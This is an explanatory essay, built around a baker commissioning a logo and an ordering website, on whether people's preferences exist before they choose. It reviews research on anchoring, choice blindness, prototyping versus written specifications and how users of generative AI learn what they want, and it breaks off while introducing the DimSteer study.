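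Whether the brief would also change what she likes is harder to predict. After asking for warmth, she might judge every draft by how warm it is. But she wrote the brief before she had any reaction to a draft, so the words had no reaction to displace. The closest evidence that Wilson and colleagues mention is Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), which found that people who described a face from memory were then worse at remembering it, though they had already seen the face when they described it. A direct test would have half of a group of clients write a brief before seeing any drafts, show everyone the same drafts, and phone them all a month after they chose.

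Thinking for longer may not solve the baker's problem. Wilson and colleagues allow that a long, thorough analysis might not do the same harm as a few minutes of writing, but they also cite a study in which people who analysed their reasons on four occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Some parts of a brief are more like the can opener. For example, the logo has to be cheap to print on a paper bag, and the baker can write that down with little risk of talking herself into a preference she doesn't have.

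For the rest, the poster experiment suggests that the designer should let her choose before he asks her why. Wilson and colleagues report that people can concentrate on how something makes them feel, without trying to explain it, and keep their original attitude. He will still want reasons eventually, but he can treat them as guesses. If she blames the colour of the fourth draft, he can change only the colour, as he could with the wobbly line, and see whether she still turns it down.

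## Do choices reveal a stable preference or help to create it?

Changing only the colour of the fourth draft tests the baker's complaint fairly if she likes the rest of it equally at both showings, but she may not. What she said about the draft the first time could affect how she sees it the second time, and picking the tenth draft could make her like that draft more.

On one view, a person already has a preference before choosing, and the choice reveals it. Economists generally assume something like this when they explain the price a shopper will pay by the pleasure she expects. On another view, developed by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, people often form a preference while they are choosing, influenced by the options and how the question is asked. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. People can still have lasting tastes, and someone who has always hated liquorice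 will turn it down however you ask. The dispute is about how much ordinary choices depend on such tastes.

If a choice only reveals a preference, factors unrelated to the options shouldn't change that preference. Several groups of psychologists have tried to change people's preferences with such factors.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70, without mentioning the prices. The students first said whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their social security number, so a student whose number ended in 25 said whether she would pay $25 for a box of Belgian chocolates. They then stated the most they would pay for each product.

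The students had a reason to answer honestly, because each could end up buying one product. A random device determined whether the yes-or-no answer or the stated maximum would count. If the maximum counted, a random draw set the price, and the student bought the product only if that price was no higher than her maximum. She therefore couldn't lower the price by stating a low maximum.

Nobody's liking for wine depends on their social security number, but the students with high numbers offered far more:

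| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of numbers | Average offer, highest fifth of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The number worked as an *anchor*, a figure that pulls later estimates towards it. The students with the highest numbers offered more than twice as much for the average wine as those with the lowest numbers offered for the rare one. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the rare wine above the average one and the keyboard above the trackball.

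Ariely and colleagues think that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay between $5 and $30 for the average wine. Her number is 25, so she is asked whether she would pay $25. That price is within her range, so she could answer either way, and she says yes. She then makes her later answers consistent with that one. If the average wine is worth at least $25, for example, the rare one must be worth more. Someone who saw only her later answers would conclude that she knew exactly what each bottle was worth to her.

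The students may have known too little about the products. To rule this out, the researchers ran another experiment with something that has no shop price and that people could try beforehand. They played 132 people a high-pitched noise for 30 seconds, then asked some whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was about 40 cents after the 10-cent question and about 60 cents after the 50-cent question. People who had heard no price asked for 44 cents on average.

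These experiments give a designer reason to doubt the baker's answers when she is asked to score each draft out of ten or say what she would pay for it. Asking which of two drafts she prefers seems more reliable, since the anchors changed the prices students gave but not the order in which they ranked the items. But the students could have ranked a rare wine above an average one without consulting their own tastes, because a rare wine is plainly supposed to be better, whereas there is no such public ranking for two drawings of bread.

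How people rank options can also depend on whether they see them together. Ariely and colleagues describe a study by Hsee and others in which people assessed two political candidates. One would bring 1,000 jobs to the district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who judged each candidate separately favoured the first, while those who saw both side by side favoured the second, presumably because it is hard to tell whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without a comparison. The baker's choice of draft could change in the same way if the designer showed the drafts one at a time and then all together.

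### The face they turned down

A more drastic way to test a choice is to give people the option they rejected and see how they respond. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, did this with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards, the participant pointed at one, and the experimenter laid both face down and slid the chosen card across the table. For three of the pairs, a card showing the other face was hidden behind each visible card, and the experimenter slid over the hidden card instead. The participant picked up the face they had just rejected and explained why they had chosen it.

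The participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at once, or 13%. Including those who said in an interview afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to 26% at most. Some people had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and others could take as long as they liked. Even those with unlimited time and the less similar faces noticed no more than 27% of the switches at once. The researchers named this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

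Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and certain as the others. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the new face had, which can't have been why they chose the old one. Others described the original face while holding the wrong card. The same group repeated the procedure with 80 more people, who noticed 27.5% of the switches (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*). One of these participants praised the "generous nose" of a woman they had rejected.

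Hall and colleagues found similar results with jam and tea in a Swedish supermarket, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to things as hard to describe as faces. They used jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so the experimenter could switch jams by turning the jar over. Shoppers noticed about 14% of the switches at once. The total rises to about a third when it includes shoppers who later claimed to have noticed and those who only remarked that the second spoonful tasted stronger or sweeter. Even with the two most different jams, cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers noticed no more than half of the switches. Promising some shoppers the product they chose as a gift made no difference for jam, and those expecting to take the tea home noticed fewer switches (20%) than those who weren't (46%).

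A shopper who doesn't notice that her jam was switched may still prefer the grapefruit she chose. She may have trusted the label, or focused more on the woman asking her questions than on the jam. We would need to know what she would choose next time to tell whether the switch affected her preference.

### Choosing again after a switch

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice. In the first round, the experimenters switched three of the six choices that each participant had to explain. Participants rated both faces after each explanation. The second round had no switches, and at the end participants rated every face on its own.

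Without a switch, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, they went back to their original choice only 56.6% of the time. In the final ratings, they scored their original choice 1.2 points out of ten above the other face without a switch, and 0.2 points above it after one.

Neither view in its simplest form predicts the 56.6%. If people had consulted a fixed preference both times, the switch would have made no difference, and they would have repeated about 93% of their choices. If all that mattered was which face they believed they had chosen, they would have stuck with the new face as reliably as other people stuck with a face they really had chosen, and would have gone back to the original only about 7% of the time. The original preference seems to have survived in a weaker form.

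Spending longer looking at the new face might partly explain why people warmed to it, but it doesn't account for the whole change. To test the effect of looking time, the researchers had another 20 people hold either the chosen or the rejected card for ten seconds, without misleading them about which it was. These people repeated 88% of their choices after holding the chosen face and 78% after holding the rejected one, a difference that could easily be chance. In a comparison group where the cards really were switched, people repeated about 62% of their choices after a switch.

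The participants also went back to their original choice more often after switches they noticed (82.5%) than after those they missed (43.8%). But people are more likely to report a switch when they felt confident about the choice, so the missed switches may have involved pairs they hardly cared about. The difference therefore does not show that an unnoticed switch overwrites a preference. The comparison between 93.3% and 56.6% avoids this problem because the experimenters decided at random which choices to switch.

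Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *The right face at the wrong place* that people rejected an outcome they wanted when they reached it through an incorrect action, and that this also changed their later preferences.

### Did the participants really fail to notice?

Some philosophers have suggested that the participants changed their choice rather than being mistaken about it. On this view, someone who is handed the second face may look at it, start to like it, and give her honest reasons for liking it. She is wrong about what she preferred ten seconds ago, but she does now prefer the second face. This fits the later choices in the 2013 experiment and makes the explanations seem less like inventions. But it also means that handing someone the wrong card can be enough to change what they like, which is a problem for the idea that a choice reveals a settled preference.

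Another possibility is that the participants never took the faces in properly. Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015) tested this on 37 students in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*. After a round of choices with some switches, each student saw a face from an earlier pair beside a computer-generated lookalike and had to say which one was familiar. They did about equally well after switches they had noticed (92.5% correct) and switches they had missed (89.1%). They had more trouble remembering whether they had chosen the face, getting this right 73% of the time after noticing a switch and 44% after missing one.

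Even that information may be recoverable. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) describes an experiment in which 88 people rated how sympathetic 20 faces looked. A computer then showed them three of their ratings, altered by three points out of ten, and they noticed 40.5% of the alterations. Later the researchers told them that some ratings had been false and asked for the original ones. People gave the false rating less than 3% of the time, though their answers leaned slightly towards it. This suggests that people can accept a false record of their opinion without coming to hold that opinion, although a changed rating is less dramatic than a changed face.

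Participants may also notice the switch and say nothing, because telling a researcher that she has handed them the wrong card means accusing her of a mistake or a trick. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, made objecting easier by making the researcher look less reliable. Partway through a computer version of the face experiment, a fake Windows error appeared and an actor came in to fix it. He acted confident with some students and told others that he didn't really know how to deal with this kind of error. The next time the cards were switched, 44% of the students who had seen him act unsure pressed a button saying that they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had seen him act confident.

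By the last switch, the gap had shrunk to 30% against 15%, which could be due to chance. In two further experiments, a hint beforehand that the researchers were incompetent had a similar effect, which faded just as quickly. People given the hint also pressed the button slightly more often when there had been no switch, which suggests that they had become more willing to complain, not just better at spotting switches. Most of the students who had met the bungler still accepted the wrong face.

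The most serious challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), which measured people's pupils and recorded what they said. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer. On eight trials, the computer showed them the wrong photograph, and they had five seconds to look at it before explaining their choice. They reported 56% of the switches at the time. Afterwards the researchers revealed the trick and asked everyone to pick out the switched pairs from a sheet showing every pair. People correctly identified 115 of the 138 switches they had not reported. Nine of the ten participants who had reported no switches said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

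Pupils widen when something surprises us, and on average they widened after a switch whether or not people reported it. In an earlier eye-tracking study, Pärnamets and others had also found wider pupils after unreported switches, but they attributed this to mental effort rather than noticing.

The case is weaker for faces, which most of the earlier studies used. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't reported. These later identifications also may not show that participants noticed the switches at the time. A participant who learns about the trick and sees the pairs again might remember that she chose the lake and then talked about the mountain, and only then work out what had happened. Participants also have more reason to suspect a bug or a slip of the finger when a computer shows the wrong picture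 than when someone slides the wrong card across the table.

Choice blindness is therefore probably rarer than the 13% figure suggests, and some of the people who praised the wrong face were being polite. This matters less for the later choices, because someone who silently noticed the switch had no obvious reason to choose the new face in the second round, except perhaps to be consistent with what she had said aloud.

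### Liking a thing more because you chose it

Psychologists believed that choosing something makes people like it more long before anyone tried the card trick. In the usual experiment, which goes back to Brehm (1956), people rate a set of things such as paintings, choose between two they rated about equally, then rate everything again. The rating of the chosen painting tends to go up and that of the rejected one down.

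Chen and Risen (2010) argued that this would happen even if choosing never changed anyone's preferences. Suppose the baker's real liking is 7 out of 10 for logo A and 5 for logo B, and never changes, but each rating she gives is a point too high or a point too low, with equal probability. One time in four, she will rate both logos 6. An experimenter picks this pair because the ratings are tied and asks her to choose. She chooses A because she likes it more. When she rates the logos again, her ratings will average 7 for A and 5 for B, so the chosen logo will seem to have gained a point and the rejected one to have lost a point. The apparent change comes from errors in the first ratings, and the experimenter can tell from her choice which rating was too low and which was too high.

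To show that this happens, Chen and Risen had some people rate the paintings twice before choosing. Johansson and colleagues report that the ratings of the two paintings moved apart just as they did in the usual experiment, and the choice can't have caused this because people hadn't made it yet.

This means that the usual experiment can't answer the question, but choosing may still have an effect. Later researchers looked for designs in which the choice carries no information about what people already like. Sharot and others asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had shown only nonsense symbols, so the choices were guesses. When people were told which destination they had "chosen", they rated it higher than before, but they didn't rate the other one lower. Some of these changes were still there three years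 later. Coppin and others found that people gave higher ratings to smells they had paid for without knowing what they would get, perhaps to justify the expense.

According to Johansson and colleagues, a review of four studies that avoided Chen and Risen's problem found a small average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Holden (2013) also objected that guessing between two things you can't see is hardly a choice.

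The card trick avoids the problem in another way. The experimenters switched a random half of the pairs that people explained, so the face someone received didn't depend on which one they preferred. Johansson and colleagues could therefore compare people who received the left-hand face with people who received the right-hand one, regardless of their original choice. Each group later favoured the face it had received, and their final ratings differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation. But people had also explained aloud why they liked that face, and putting reasons into words can itself change what someone likes. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of believing that they had chosen the face.

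### How often people give the same answer twice

A preference formed on the spot may still be worth acting on if it lasts. The face experiments give some idea of how often people repeat a choice between two options. In the trials without a switch, they chose the same face again between 78% and 93% of the time. The rate was lowest among people who had spent ten seconds holding the face they rejected.

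Ratings look less consistent than choices. In the experiment with altered scores, people gave exactly the same rating out of ten for 45.8% of the faces whose scores the computer had left alone. This figure isn't directly comparable with those for choices between two things, because chance alone produces fewer matches on a ten-point scale. The researchers asked people to recall their ratings rather than judge the faces afresh, which may have raised the figure.

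All of these repeats took place within a single session, so the baker would probably be less consistent over a month. The 93% may also overstate how stable the preferences were to begin with, because those participants had held the face they chose, praised it and rated it before they chose again. If believing that you chose a face makes you like it more, some of their consistency came from the first choice itself.

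People should be more consistent when one option is clearly better for them than the other. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the baker has a usual liking for each logo, but that her liking on any occasion varies around it with a standard deviation of one point out of ten. If the variation is independent each time and follows a normal distribution, the chances are:

| Gap between her usual likings | Chance that she picks the one she usually prefers | Chance that two picks agree |
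|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 1 point | 76% | 64% |
| 2 points | 92% | 86% |
| 3 points | 98% | 97% |

The one-point standard deviation is an assumption, and a more fickle client would need wider gaps. Some of the experiments fit the general pattern. Shoppers were more likely to notice a jam switch if they had rated the two jams further apart, though this wasn't true of tea. In the second pupil experiment, people reported fewer switches between faces that were about equally attractive. The 2005 study found that the similarity of the two faces made no difference, but faces can look quite different and still be equally attractive.

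### When to trust a pick

The designer can find out most of what he needs by asking the baker again after a week or two. He should put the tenth draft beside its closest rivals in a new arrangement and ask which she prefers, without reminding her what she chose. If he says "this is the one you liked", he adds the same influence that the card trick relied on, and he will learn very little from her agreement. He should also say that he might have mixed up the drafts, because she may then correct him more readily than if he presents the logo with great confidence.

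If the baker picks the same draft several times under these conditions, he can rely on her choice, but he still won't know whether she had that preference before she saw any drafts. The people who rated their random holiday destinations higher for three years can't have been revealing an existing preference when they guessed. This doesn't matter for a shop sign, because the sign has to suit the preference the baker has now, wherever it came from. It would matter if he wanted to know what she would have chosen from different drafts, or whether her standards will shift again as she sees more.

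If her answer keeps changing between the same two drafts, she probably likes them about equally. Her pick is then least reliable, but a wrong pick also matters least because she would be nearly as happy with the other draft. The designer can use whichever she picks for the sign. He should be more careful about basing the designs for the paper bags, the menu and the van on that pick, because it is close to random.

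## Do prototypes bring out requirements that questions miss?

A designer can redraw a logo in an afternoon, so he can find out what the baker likes by showing her drafts. Programs usually take longer. Suppose the baker now hires a programmer so that customers can order bread online. The programmer could question her until he has a full description of the ordering page, and only then write it. Or he could build a *prototype*, a quick and partial version, and see what she says when she uses it.

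Either way, he needs her *requirements*, which are descriptions of what the software has to do and the limits it has to stay within. "Customers can order until 6 p.m. for the next morning" and "the page must load within two seconds" are both requirements. For decades, the standard advice was to write all of them down before anyone started programming.

That advice came from bad experiences. The software engineer Barry Boehm (1988) recounts in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* that the earliest programmers wrote some code and then fixed its problems. Even well-designed programs often suited their users so badly that the users rejected them or paid for an expensive rebuild. By 1956, developers of large systems had divided the work into stages, with a specification before the code. A 1970 version of this, the *waterfall model*, became the basis of most government and industry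 standards for buying software.

Cost was another argument. In *Specify First or Build First?*, a survey of empirical studies, Kwan and Berry cite an estimate that correcting an error after delivery costs about 200 times as much as correcting it while working out the requirements. A written list also helps with coordinating several suppliers, controlling costs and setting criteria for accepting the finished work, according to slides from the USC Center for Systems and Software Engineering.

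Not everybody worked this way. Larman and Basili found examples of software built in repeated short rounds from the mid-1950s onwards, including a Project Mercury team whose rounds lasted half a day. Even the 1970 waterfall model included a "build it twice" step.

### Boehm's rule for what to leave open

In 1988, Boehm quoted users who said "I'll know it when I see it" (IKIWISI), and in 2000 he put the abbreviation in the title of an article, *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*. He argued that IKIWISI, rapid change and COTS ("commercial off-the-shelf" software, which a company buys ready-made) had together unsettled the old approach, in which a requirements document had to be complete, consistent, traceable and testable. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, says the phrase "chills the blood of business analysts". These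 analysts, who collect requirements, imagine their team guessing at the right software and hearing "try again".

In *Spiral Development*, Boehm (2000) lists the assumptions behind specifying everything first. One is that people can know the requirements before anyone builds the system. He thinks this is generally untrue of new interactive systems, because users asked what screen layout they need will generally answer "I'll know it when I see it" (IKIWISI). Other assumptions are that the requirements won't change much and that there is enough time to finish each stage before starting the next. If all the assumptions hold, Boehm thinks the project should write its requirements first.

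Otherwise, he recommends working in cycles. In each cycle, the people with a stake in the system agree on objectives, compare alternatives, look for the largest risks and decide how to reduce them. That may mean building a prototype for one part and writing a detailed specification for another. He advises specifying something precisely if leaving it open is risky, and leaving it open if specifying it is risky. He would leave screen layouts open. He describes a specification for an editing program that required a button on the window for every operation. The buttons left too little room for the text, and the developer couldn't move any of them into menus because the specification had fixed the layout.

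Boehm measures a risk by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose writing every screen into the baker's contract brings a 50% chance of an awkward layout that costs $4,000 to change, while leaving the layout open brings a 20% chance of a $1,000 dispute. The expected losses are $2,000 and $200, so she should leave the layout open. But if leaving the rules on customers' card details open brings a 5% chance of losing $100,000, the expected loss is $5,000, so she should pay somebody $500 to write those rules down.

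Boehm gives an example from the early 1980s, when a large government organisation hired the contractor TRW to build an information system for more than a thousand users. Relying largely on surveys of what users needed, the two sides agreed in the contract that the system would respond in less than a second. After two thousand pages of requirements had been written, the software architects found that this would take a highly customised design costing nearly $100 million. The customer and TRW then built a prototype of the user interface and found that users would be satisfied 90% of the time with a four-second response, which a $30 million system could deliver.

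These users had asked for something quite precise, but they may not have known how little they would mind waiting. Asking whether they would accept three more seconds to save $70 million might also have helped, although people who had never used the system would have been guessing. This is also a single story, told by someone recommending his own method.

### Seven teams and one program

Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt had tried to compare the two approaches under more controlled conditions at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1982, and reported the results in *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (1984). Seven teams of two or three students had ten weeks to write the same small program, which estimated the cost of a software project. Four teams had to present a requirements specification in week 3 and a design specification in week 6. The other three had to demonstrate a prototype in week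 5 instead. The course leaders gave every team feedback, and at the end they tried the programs and scored them out of ten. Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) give the averages in *Prototyping and Specifying*:

| | Specifying teams | Prototyping teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per team | 584 | 325 |
| Lines of code | 3,391 | 2,064 |
| Functionality | 6.1 | 4.8 |
| Robustness | 5.1 | 3.9 |
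| Ease of use | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Ease of learning | 3.7 | 4.9 |

The prototyping teams did about 45% less work and wrote about 40% less code than the specifying teams. Their programs were easier to learn and use, but did less and failed more readily. The specifying teams had more coherent designs and found it easier to fit the parts together. Kwan and Berry report a difference in attitude that may explain some of this. When somebody suggested a new feature, a specifying team would call it "just another sentence in the spec", while a prototyping team would promise to add it if there was time.

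There are other explanations for the savings. The specifying teams had to write two documents that the prototyping teams didn't. They also had less programming experience (36 months on average, against 53) and much less experience with Pascal, the language they used (7 months against 18). The prototyping teams were smaller, with seven people in three teams against eleven in four, so the hours per person fell by only about a third. With so few teams, chance could also have affected the result. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so even if the three prototyping teams had worked the fewest hours of all, that would happen by chance one time in 35.

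The experiment compared two ways of building a program without measuring whether users knew what they wanted, which is the bigger problem for the baker. All seven teams took their formulas from the same textbook, and the main thing left to design was the user interface. The prototyping teams scored better for ease of use, as you would expect if people discover what they want from a screen by using one. But those teams also had a working program by the middle of the course, and may have used the remaining time to tidy it up.

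### Is there better evidence?

Mathiassen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 1990 with five students at Aalborg University, in two teams that could mix specifications and prototypes freely. Their programs scored higher on average than either earlier group's on all four measures, with 7.2 for functionality and 7.0 for ease of use. The teams also took longer, at 743 hours per team. The students had better computers and fewer other courses, and had helped to design the experiment. Two of the three people scoring the programs were their supervisors. Although both teams followed the same approach, one produced 4.6 lines of code an hour and the other 9.3, a far larger gap than the one between the averages for the two approaches in 1982 (5.8 and 6.3). Mathiassen and colleagues say the findings are not conclusive.

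Kwan and Berry explain why good experiments are rare. Researchers can afford to repeat a small student project many times, but its results may not apply to large systems, and hardly any company will pay to build a large system twice. Programmers also differ in how effective they are. In a 1965 experiment, one experienced programmer was 28 times as effective as another with equal experience.

Researchers have asked companies about finished projects. In one study that Kwan and Berry describe, MacCormack and others studied 29 products from 17 internet software companies. A panel of 14 industry observers tended to rate products higher when customers had tried them earlier. In a later study of 29 projects, early prototyping was associated with higher productivity and fewer defects reported by customers. Projects with more complete requirements specifications were also more productive, but this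 advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for other practices. Both studies relied on companies' answers to questionnaires, and well-run companies may both show customers prototypes sooner and do other things better. Kwan and Berry conclude that there are too few studies to support a general claim.

In *A Method for Extracting and Stating Software Requirements*, Ravid and Berry (2000) describe a case closer to the baker's situation. Ravid was an engineer on a simulator for generating infrared scenes, which eventually grew to more than 200,000 lines of code. Its future users struggled to say what they needed because the system would completely change how they worked. After several frustrating attempts to finish the specification, the team quickly built a prototype of the user interface. The prototype exposed major misunderstandings and many contradictory requirements, which the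 team then resolved.

But a prototype may help mainly by making everyone think about the problem twice, as Berry and Wing (1984) suggested in *Specifying and Prototyping*. They had seen projects succeed after either a careful formal specification or a prototype, and conjectured that both methods worked because the finished program was a second pass through the problem. In both cases, a computer had also checked the first pass, so nobody could skip the difficult parts.

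People can learn a lot by rewriting a description, as two projects in Kwan and Berry's survey show. A team specifying a control system for a national power plant twice ran out of money before building began, and used each delay to revise the requirements. While writing the second version, they realised that a project based on the first would have been a disaster. In the other project, Lihua Ou wrote a drawing program for Berry, who insisted that she first describe it in a user's manual. She had planned two months for the manual but took nearly five, producing eleven versions, some of which corrected large misunderstandings. The programming then took 1.7 months instead of the planned four, and she finished on time. But Berry had used earlier prototypes of the program, and a manual is an unusual specification because it takes the reader through using something that doesn't exist yet.

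The simulator's effect is harder to attribute to a second pass, since the team had already made several attempts at the specification. But its users weren't familiar with the diagrams the team had been using to write the requirements, so a plain manual might also have worked. To test whether the prototype itself helps, a researcher could interview a group of clients, then show half of them a prototype and take the other half through a written draft for the same amount of time. The researcher would count the new requirements from each half and check how many the clients still wanted after using the finished program.

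### What people miss in a demonstration

Ravid and Berry also describe what can go wrong after a successful demonstration. When reviewers from a standards body asked about the simulator, Ravid used the prototype to answer them, until one asked, "Where is all this information written?" Some of it was in the specification or other documents, but some was written nowhere. Everyone who had worked on the prototype knew and agreed with the unwritten part, but a programmer who joined later would have had to guess it.

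A programmer who has only the prototype can't tell which parts of it anybody wanted. Some of its behaviour may be a shortcut taken to get it finished, or a leftover from an idea the users rejected. A missing feature may still be wanted, since people usually prototype only the parts they understand least. Ravid and Berry recommend deciding, before building a prototype, what it is meant to settle, writing that down, and linking each part of the prototype to the matching sentence in the specification.

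The baker can also get less out of the demonstration than she could. She may spend twenty minutes on the colour of the "Order" button because it is in front of her, and never mention what should happen when a customer wants a refund. If the page seems to work, she may ask to start using it on Monday, even though the programmer may have left out the parts that handle mistakes or many customers at once. If he agrees and keeps adding to the prototype, he may end up with the tangled, unplanned code that the waterfall model was meant to prevent. Temporary fixes can also become permanent. Boehm's 1988 paper gives the example of a user who welcomes an offer to make some equipment codes clearer, but explains that a committee has just made the existing ones the company standard.

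Some assumptions concern things outside the program. *Scientific American* wanted to reduce the costs, errors and delays in processing its subscriptions. According to Boehm, a software firm replaced the tabulating machines with a computer, although most of the trouble came from the clerical work around them. The new system cost more, made more errors and took longer. Boehm thinks the same would have happened if the firm had developed the software in cycles. Anyone watching the computer print bills in a demonstration could have been satisfied.

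### What somebody has to write down

A demonstration shows a few things the program does, but some requirements concern everything it might do. Watching a customer place an order won't show the baker that the program never reveals one customer's address to another. Boehm thinks a full written specification is the most effective starting point for software such as secure operating systems, and that precision is very important where separate firms' components have to fit together or where a mismatch could be dangerous.

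Rare cases are easy to miss simply because a demonstration is unlikely to include them. If one order in a thousand involves a payment that goes through just as the connection fails, a demonstration with 20 randomly chosen orders has a 2% chance of including one (1 − 0.999²⁰). The baker would probably have a firm opinion about charging someone for an order that failed, but nothing on the screen would prompt her to give it.

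Writing a specification can prompt questions about missing requirements. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams worked on a gateway that decided whether to send messages over a secure or an insecure line. One team used conventional methods, and the other also described the security functions in a formal, mathematical language. The conventional team sent the customer about 40 questions, of which roughly three (8%) were about exceptional conditions. The other team sent about 60, of which roughly eight (14%) were. Using the formal language took about 25% more effort, and with only one team using each method, the difference in questions could have come from the people. Still, having to specify exactly what happens in every case could plausibly reveal cases that nobody has decided how to handle.

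The baker's reaction to the page doesn't settle her legal duties. If the law requires her to list allergens, the programmer has to include them even if she thinks the page looks better without them. He should get that requirement from the law or a lawyer, and a prototype can only help him find out where she would like the list to go.

### When an AI model builds the prototype

AI models can now produce a rough interface from a written description, so showing people something early takes much less work. *GUIDE* (2025) combines a language model that generates interfaces with Figma, a design tool where people can edit them. It is meant to help developers make prototypes quickly, but faster prototyping doesn't by itself show that clients learn more about what they want.

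*From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) reports two tests of a similar assistant. Both started from user stories, short statements of what a user wants to do, such as "as a customer, I want to repeat last week's order". In one test, crowdworkers rated model-generated interface components on a nine-point scale. The median was eight on three measures and seven on the fourth, and ratings for the clarity of the text were slightly lower. In the other test, participants built components either with the assistant or in a control condition. Crowdworkers judged that the components made with the assistant fulfilled the user stories better on average, though for some stories they rated the control components higher.

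The user stories existed before the model generated any screens, and the ratings measured how well the screens matched those stories. The ratings therefore don't show whether seeing a prototype helped clients notice requirements they had left out. A client could give a prototype full marks for fulfilling her stories whether or not it made her realise that she had omitted the one she cared about most.

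Generated prototypes may also make Ravid and Berry's problem worse. If the programmer asks a model for a page where customers can order bread, it may add customer accounts, a discount code and a choice of delivery times, because such pages often have them. Even if the baker doesn't object to the delivery times, the programmer still needs to ask whether she has anyone to deliver the bread.

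## What do users of generative AI learn about their wishes only from its output?

The baker could also skip the programmer and type her request into an AI model herself. A *prompt* such as "make a page where customers can order bread" is a specification, because she writes it before the page exists and the model produces the page from it. It is very incomplete, since it doesn't mention refunds or which loaves should come first, and the model fills those gaps. But the page takes a minute and costs almost nothing, so she can write a careless prompt, look at the result and correct whatever bothers her.

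When a user corrects a generated page, she may have wanted the same page all along and be learning what the model can do, or which words it responds to, rather than what she wants.

### What the user has to guess

People who study software have long described two difficulties in using it: working out which actions will get you what you want, and making sense of what the program did. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models add a third, the *gulf of envisioning*, which is the distance between what someone first has in mind and a prompt that would get them a good result. In a word processor, designers have already done most of the work of closing this distance. They provided a "Bold" button because they foresaw that people would want bold text, whereas a chatbot gives its users an empty box.

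One example is a toast for a friend's retirement party. The prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will produce a usable but generic toast. In a better prompt, the user explains that Taylor is their best friend and is retiring, and asks for a warm, funny toast that lasts about five minutes and mentions golf. To write that prompt, the user has to guess what the model can do with the task, how to ask for it, and what a good toast would look like.

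Guessing what to ask the model to do is hard because the user isn't doing the task. Subramonyam and colleagues compare it to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Someone with the bread in her hand notices that she has to open the jar first. Someone writing her own speech may likewise realise halfway through that she hasn't said how she met Taylor, but she never reaches that point if she hands over the writing.

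The right wording for a prompt is hard to guess because small changes to it can change the output a lot, and few people know how asking for "punchy" will change a toast. A user who has typed only her goal also has little to compare the draft with, so she may find it hard to say whether the model could do better, or how. Subramonyam and colleagues worry that such a user will fixate on the first draft and polish it when a quite different toast would have suited her better.

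This last point challenges the idea that people know what they like when they see it, since it implies that they judge worse if they haven't thought beforehand. Part of Subramonyam and colleagues' evidence is an early study of artists drawing still lifes. Experts gave higher marks to the drawings of those who had first moved the objects around, touched them and looked at them from different sides. But these artists were exploring real objects, so the study supports exploring before committing more than it supports writing a long prompt. Subramonyam and colleagues base their theory on earlier psychology and an analysis of existing interfaces, and they don't measure how far people's prompts fall short of what they want.

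*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the gulf as a core challenge, so better models don't seem to have removed it. *Feedforward in Generative AI* (2025) proposes showing users a preview before they submit a prompt, such as an outline of the expected text from which they can delete a paragraph. This would save some trial and error, but users would still be judging by reacting to what they see, only earlier and with less effort.

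### What a disappointing picture teaches

Studies of image generators describe users learning different things from the output. *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2023) describes someone who asked for the Cheshire Cat from *Alice in Wonderland*, concluded from the pictures that the tool didn't recognise the name, and asked for a smiling cat with a large face. This user had learned about the tool and still wanted roughly the same cat.

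*ID.8* (2023) looks at making visual stories with AI. One user had a particular look in mind but didn't know the names of styles, and the best description they could offer was "make it look like my fairy godparents". *ID.8* recommends giving users a library of pictures with the prompts that produced them, which would help somebody who knows what look they want but can't name it.

Another remark in *A Word is Worth a Thousand Pictures* is the hardest to interpret. After including "1969 poster" in a prompt, the participants said the results were on "the very artsy side which is probably less what we want". They might have just discovered that they disliked artsy pictures, or they might have already known that but not realised that those words would produce them. Either could lead to the same change in the prompt, so a researcher has to find out what people wanted before they saw any pictures.

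### Sliders for changes nobody had asked for

*DimSteer*, the system that gives writers controls over the style of AI-written text, comes with a study that tried to do this. Its controls come from the model's own drafts, and it finds them in several steps:

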